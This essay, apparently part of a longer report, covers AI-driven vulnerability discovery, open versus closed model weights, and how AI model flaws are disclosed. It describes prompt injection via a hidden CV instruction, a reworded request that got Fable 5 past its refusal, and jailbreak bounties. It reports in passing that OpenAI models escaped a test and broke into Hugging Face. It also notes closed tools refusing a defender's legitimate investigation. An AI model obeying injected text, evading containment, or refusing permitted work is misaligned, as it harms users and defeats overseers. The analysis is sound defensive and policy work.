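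Access has since widened. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its newer Mythos model to security professionals through a three-level verification programme, and moved Glasswing's members into one of the levels. Applicants need a paid account. OpenAI said in September that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, including police and defence organisations. Governments sometimes keep flaws secret for spying, so such agencies may not report what they find, even if they are approved.

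### What did they find?

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system.

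These are the companies' own figures, but outsiders checked some of Anthropic's work on open-source projects. Six security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model had rated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws too high.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is much less impressed. He counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's open-source figures by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Just 15 of those fixes were new since early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone, so a fairer comparison is with the roughly 5,100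 flaws that maintainers had received, based on the breakdown in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Still, only about 4% of those had been fixed.

The figures appear to leave out flaws that partners fixed in their own code, such as Mozilla's. They may also miss some open-source fixes, since Garrity himself traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic. He found that attackers had exploited only two of these and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the programme is supposed to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them, so the low number could also mean that it is working.

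### Is the head start long enough?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from February. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got about as far as a model from November 2025.

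If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between early August and early November. The original partners would have had four to seven months to prepare. Those who joined in June would have had two to five, and a security team that first got access in October would have had at most one month.

Repairs can easily take longer. PHP's developers needed 58 days to turn a report into a patched version. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, the credit-rating agency Moody's found, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If owners took that long to install a fix like PHP's, the whole process would last about five months, even if someone had found the flaw on the first day. Mozilla can do a great deal in five months because it can fix its own code and update its users' software automatically,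 but a hospital with a scanner that runs on an old operating system may gain nothing from that time.

The real head start may be longer. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best closed models. It did not take full control in any of 41 tests based on known Chrome flaws, while the best closed models did so in about 20. On the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

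However, Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Open models make repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models it tested. The simulated network had no alarms or defenders, though, and on a real network each failure could set off an alarm.

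### The case for open weights

On 27 July, the chip company NVIDIA and more than 35 others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools. They argued that defenders should be able to inspect, adapt and run powerful models on their own computers. Their main example was a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a founding member whose website distributes open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed AI tools blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

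The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test. This weakens the idea that closed models are safe because their developers control them. It also shows why a victim may not want to depend on an AI company, or send it private code and records of an attack. A bank or a hospital may have similar reasons to check its software locally.

But Hugging Face needed a model that would read its logs, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. That is a good reason to keep such models available and reduce needless refusals, but it doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the most capable hacking model. OpenAI partly addressed the problem two weeks later by including responding to attacks among the uses of Daybreak Blue. A company that hasn't already applied may still have to wait for approval during an attack.

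Open weights also protect defenders from losing access. In 2026 the American government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers could do nothing about it, but they would have kept any copies they had downloaded of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. The alliance warned that broad restrictions on open models would make everyone dependent on a few closed providers.

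Its members have commercial reasons to say so. NVIDIA sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, did not join, as Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* points out. Some members, including Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA, were also launch partners in Glasswing. They can use Mythos whatever happens to open models, so smaller companies have more at stake.

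The alliance says that open models should come with strong safeguards and clear rules against misuse, but nobody can enforce either on a criminal who has downloaded the weights. The alliance also points out that closed models can be misused, but that doesn't show that the risks are equally large.

### How much does one more open model add?

Researchers were arguing about open weights well before these models existed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and others, argues that the risks of releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits. It calls the comparison with open-source software misleading because a developer can't make everyone replace a faulty model, and people who want to misuse it can keep the old copy. It suggests alternatives such as releasing models in stages and giving researchers supervised access.

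In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors argued that warnings like this often lacked a proper comparison. They proposed measuring marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. An analyst describes the threat, the harm that already occurs and the existing defences, then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how easily people could defend against the added harm, and states what remains uncertain. They found that most earlier studies had left out some of these steps. For automated searches for vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk to be low at the time, partly because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use AI too.

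The same test leads to a different conclusion for the best models of 2026. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos, attackers would gain abilities that Kimi K3 doesn't give them, as the Chrome tests show. Defences are also weaker than they were in 2024, because maintainers are already struggling to handle the large number of valid reports. But publishing another model no better than Kimi K3 would add little to what attackers can already do. Seger's team was right that some models would become too dangerous to release without precautions, and the test by Kapoor's team helps identify which ones.

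One problem with the test is that its baseline rises whenever a better open model is released. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the Chrome tests and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so someone could call the risk added by Kimi K3 small. The next developer could say the same about a model that scores 40%, until open models match Mythos. This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's example of ten laboratories that each publish because another soon will. Comparing every new model with the best open model as of a fixed date would show how much risk the releases add in total.

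The benefits of openness have grown as well, but unevenly. In Forescout's tests, the open model Kimi K2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on four simple exercises. On a real program used in Wi-Fi equipment, Opus found a serious, exploitable flaw in three of five attempts, and the open model DeepSeek v3.2 did so in one. Kimi K2.5 and three other open models reported only flaws that weren't real or exploitable, so a small company relying on one of those four would have wasted its time.

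### Delays, patches and subsidies

A developer could keep a model closed for a while and then publish the weights. A fixed release date would be predictable, but repairs to vulnerable software might not be ready by then. It would be safer to wait until an equally capable open model exists, when release would add little risk, or until maintainers have checked and repaired the most important programs. Someone independent should decide when those checks and repairs are done, because a company that profits from keeping its model closed could always find another program to check.

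Anthropic has tried giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, its business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 and get suggested patches, but they can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says this carries much less risk than direct access. That is plausible, but a criminal who got past Anthropic's checks could submit a copy of Lantern, learn about an unknown flaw from the suggested patch, and write the exploit with an open model.

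Defenders with little money need subsidies as well as permission to use these models. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in cheaper access, training and support for water companies, local governments, small banks, open-source maintainers and others. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the company wants recipients to use this help within about six months. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Most of this help is the companies' own services, and a maintainer can't use credits to pay a colleague to review patches.

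Since October, Anthropic has also offered free scans to established open-source projects. It doesn't check the results before sending them, so maintainers have to. Professional testers found only one invalid report among 97 serious findings from an early version, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But the curl project, which had assessed 25 of its 34 reports by early November, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Researchers have searched curl's code so thoroughly that few serious flaws may be left, which could explain part of the difference.

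The service is meant for teams that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This avoids giving overworked volunteers more to do, but it also excludes some of the projects that most need help. Paying someone to fix the known flaws in those projects would help them more than another scan.

### Hathaway's call for coordinated repair

Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cybersecurity for Presidents Bush and Obama, argues that AI is exposing flaws that built up over decades because companies rushed to sell software before making it secure. She thinks it is no longer enough for each finder and vendor to handle disclosure separately. She calls for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations to coordinate patching nationally and internationally, and for lasting investment in automated repair. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026)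 reproduces the abstract of her article.

This would be useful whether or not the best models stay closed, because both sides depend on faster repairs. It would also help with programs that many organisations use but nobody is paid to maintain. But coordination can't produce a patch for a system its vendor no longer supports. Hathaway mentions the danger from such systems. Their owners may have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

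One reader of Schneier's blog noted that Hathaway's article allows 12 to 24 months for the repairs without explaining where the figure comes from. AISI's estimate suggests there may be much less time. Another reader, Clive Robinson, objected that repairing old flaws does not change the business incentives that produce new ones. Prevention does matter, but a hospital still needs patches for the software it already has.

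Hathaway also recognises that governments want to exploit some flaws and fix others, and that both the United States and China are developing AI that finds flaws. Neither country is likely to give the other a list of unpatched flaws. They could still warn each other's hospitals and power companies to install patches that are already public, since this wouldn't require either government to reveal a secret.

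## Can flaws in AI models be reported and fixed like software flaws?

Suppose Ines tests an AI assistant that helps companies choose job applicants. She finds that the website sometimes shows her another customer's files, and a programmer fixes this by adding a missing check. She also finds that if an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, the assistant may follow it and recommend the applicant. Nobody wrote code telling the assistant to do that, so the programmer has no faulty line to correct.

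The leak of customers' files is an ordinary vulnerability in the software around the model. The trouble with the CV comes from the model's learned behaviour, as do jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its developer forbids. When OpenAI started its first bug bounty, it asked people to report such problems separately because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

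### Why is a model harder to repair?

Security specialists call the CV attack "prompt injection". It resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the website's own command, so that the database can never run the text.

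David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that a language model has no such separation. The model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to the company's instructions, but this only makes the attack less likely to work. He thinks there may never be a complete fix.

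Retraining has a similar limit. A model may learn to resist the attacks in its training examples but still fail against one worded differently, much as a bad patch for Lantern might reject only Ines's test picture. Lantern's maintainer can show that a good patch covers every possible picture size, but nobody can test a model on every sentence an attacker might write.

Models also don't always respond the same way to the same input. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of hostile text that hijacks an AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. A fix might reduce the success rate to 1%, but an attacker who reaches 1,000 people's agents would still hijack about ten.

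A repair can also make the model less useful. Some developers add classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for forbidden content. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, that is 50,000 out of every 10 million. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that blocks most jailbreaks with few needless refusals, but blocking more jailbreaks usually means more needless refusals too. Even a good repair doesn't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

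The company with the CV assistant can protect itself better by limiting what the model may do. David C recommends that a model have only a person's privileges while it reads that person's text, a rule from an online discussion between two programmers. An assistant reading a stranger's CV couldn't then open personnel files. The applicant might still get an undeserved interview, but he couldn't steal anyone's data. Programmers can enforce this limit with ordinary software. The limit does much less against jailbreaks, where the harm comes from the text the model writes.

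### The dispute over Fable 5

People can also disagree about whether a model has a flaw. The American export directive that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 followed a report of a jailbreak. Researchers had given Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code's security, but after they reworded the request, it repaired the code and wrote tests for it.

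Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, said she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She argued that this was normal defensive work, not a jailbreak, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. More than 100 security experts asked the government to withdraw the directive. Everyone would agree that strangers shouldn't be able to run code on Lantern's servers, but the tester, the developer and the government can disagree about what needs fixing in a model, because a maintainer and an attacker may want the same help from it.

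Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If the classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic might notice the failures and close the account first. The 99% figure covers only one technique and doesn't show how much legitimate repair work the classifier blocks.

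Anthropic also started a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, with a scale for rating their severity. The rating depends on how widely known the technique is, how easily someone could turn it into an automated tool, and whether it unlocks one answer or many, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026). These criteria are sensible because a trick that works once for an expert is much less dangerous than one that a criminal can build into a program and sell.

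### One flaw, several companies

A weakness in one company's model may also exist in its competitors' models, and many products may use the same model. Ines would then have to work out whom to tell. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) called the reporting of harm from AI ad hoc and argued that flaws in models needed their own disclosure process.

Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside testing proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes for AI, and better ways to share reports among everyone affected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The paper that followed was *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and his co-authors. All three proposals have counterparts in software security, where CERT/CC has long passed reports to vendors that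 share a flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies could subscribe to reports by topic, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Developers need to know which version of a model has the flaw and how the tester reached it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know where to report a flaw, and the team found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. They concluded that flaw reporting for AI was "decades behind" reporting for software.

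Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a website where anyone can write one report and send it to several developers, agencies and databases. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including those unrelated to security, and has only six required fields. CERT/CC has connected the website to the platform it uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. CERT/CC staff can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, and give the flaw a CVE number.

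FLARE-AI is a real step towards the workshop's proposals, but it leaves the hardest part, acting on the reports, to the developers. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but their companies don't have to repair flaws or tell one another about them. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, but the organisations that receive them may, so details could still leak.

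### Protection for people who test models

Ines could test Lantern on her own computer without asking anyone, but to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, she has to open an account and accept the developer's terms. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading companies' terms banned much of what testers need to do, such as trying to produce forbidden content. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work.

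They suggested that companies make two promises to people testing in good faith. A company would not sue them under computer crime or copyright law, and it would try not to suspend their accounts, offering a proper appeal if it did. Universities or other independent bodies could also approve researchers in advance. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

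A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answered that the legal promise would protect only people who could later show they had followed the rules. That works for lawsuits, but a company that sees someone asking for help with a biological weapon can't wait to find out who they are. For such requests, advance approval and a quick appeal are more realistic than a promise never to suspend an account.

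Their evidence about suspensions and discouraged researchers came mostly from their own experience and their colleagues', so it can't show how common these problems were. In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, although the limits of that protection remained unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in a June 2024 policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but did not yet do the same for AI safety research.

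In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if somebody else sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and it can't prevent a criminal prosecution. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer said that the policy didn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some evidence is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has produced, so FLARE-AI doesn't accept it and directs people who have it to the authorities.

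### What do the AI companies pay for?

Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for reports of some flaws in their models. Both mainly want reports of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The table uses Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of its biological bounty, a report by the journalist Tom Quinn, and Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

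| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | New universal jailbreaks that produce detailed answers to harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biological test | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
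| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets and ways round account restrictions, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | A public programme |
| OpenAI, security | Ordinary vulnerabilities in its software | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |

OpenAI's top reward for an ordinary software vulnerability is more than three times its reward for a biological jailbreak and about 23 times its top reward for a hijacked agent. Most payments will be much lower than these maximums, but someone who can do both kinds of work has a financial reason to look for software flaws rather than AI flaws.

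Anthropic has also run bounties on classifiers before using them in public, which gives it a chance to repair weaknesses before attackers can use them. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one of these bounties. In an earlier test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total trying to get past a prototype. To succeed, they had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000, according to Willison. In a later account of its safeguards, Anthropic reported that its bounty and other tests had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and said it had remedies available. Outsiders can't easily check this, because participants in its current bounty aren't allowed to describe the jailbreaks, the classifiers or the test questions without permission.

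### What an unclaimed reward shows

An unclaimed reward is some evidence that the defence is strong. It means that the participants could not, or did not, meet the developer's conditions in the time they had. If each of 183 testers had a 1% chance of success, all of them would still fail about 16% of the time. At the same rate, about 100 of 10,000 equally skilled attackers would be expected to succeed.

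An attacker's task may also be easier than the contest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions without triggering moderation. A real attacker might need only one answer and could use any number of prompts. Some capable people also won't enter because they refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and someone who finds a jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret. An unclaimed reward for biological questions also doesn't show whether hostile text can hijack the same model while it reads e-mail.

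The number of good testers can change as well. Gray Swan, a company that runs testing contests, found in 2024 that people could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that models had since become much harder to break, but that fewer people now had both the skill and the desire to try. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, writes that attacks on agents need more technical knowledge than attacks on chatbots. If a contest produces fewer successful attacks, the models may be safer, or the best testers may have stayed away. Fredrikson sells this kind of testing, so he has an interest in saying it is still needed.

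His company's latest contest, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, offered $300,000 for prompt injections. Joint funding gives testers a reason to try each attack on more than one company's model, which could reveal shared flaws that a single company's bounty would miss.

### Should testers publish a flaw that nobody can fully fix?

Supporters of publication can argue that secrecy lets AI companies, like software vendors, put off difficult repairs. Users also need warnings, even when there is no patch. A company that learns about prompt injection can stop its CV assistant from opening personnel files right away. Publication also lets other developers check their own models, and lets governments judge safety claims without relying only on the companies that make them. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers who were unsure what they could publish sometimes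 shared findings only with close contacts, which made their work harder to reproduce and could keep the public from learning of a danger.

Opponents of publication can reply that a jailbreak is often just text, so once it is published, people with no technical skill can copy it, and it may work on several companies' models. There may be no patch for users to install, so the developer might spend months trying to block variations of it. If the jailbreak gives useful help with a biological weapon, one success could do more harm than thousands of break-ins through Lantern. The exact wording would do little to help readers protect themselves.

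This is a strong argument against publishing working jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects, but it is much weaker against publishing warnings. A tester can name the affected products, explain what an attacker could gain and tell users how to limit the damage, while giving the exact method only to the developers and CERT/CC. Warnings about hijacked agents should come quickly because users can restrict what an agent may do.

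A deadline could still put pressure on a developer without forcing anyone to publish the attack method. After 90 days, the developer could be required to state publicly what it had changed, how often the attack still worked, and how many harmless requests the fix blocked. An independent tester could check the figures in confidence.

Anthropic's bounty program forbids participants to describe jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed. Some delay is justified because a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model. But that is a reason to warn the competitor, and the case for delay weakens once the competitor has had time to respond. Publishing an old jailbreak adds little danger from open-weight models, because people who download them can often remove the refusals anyway.
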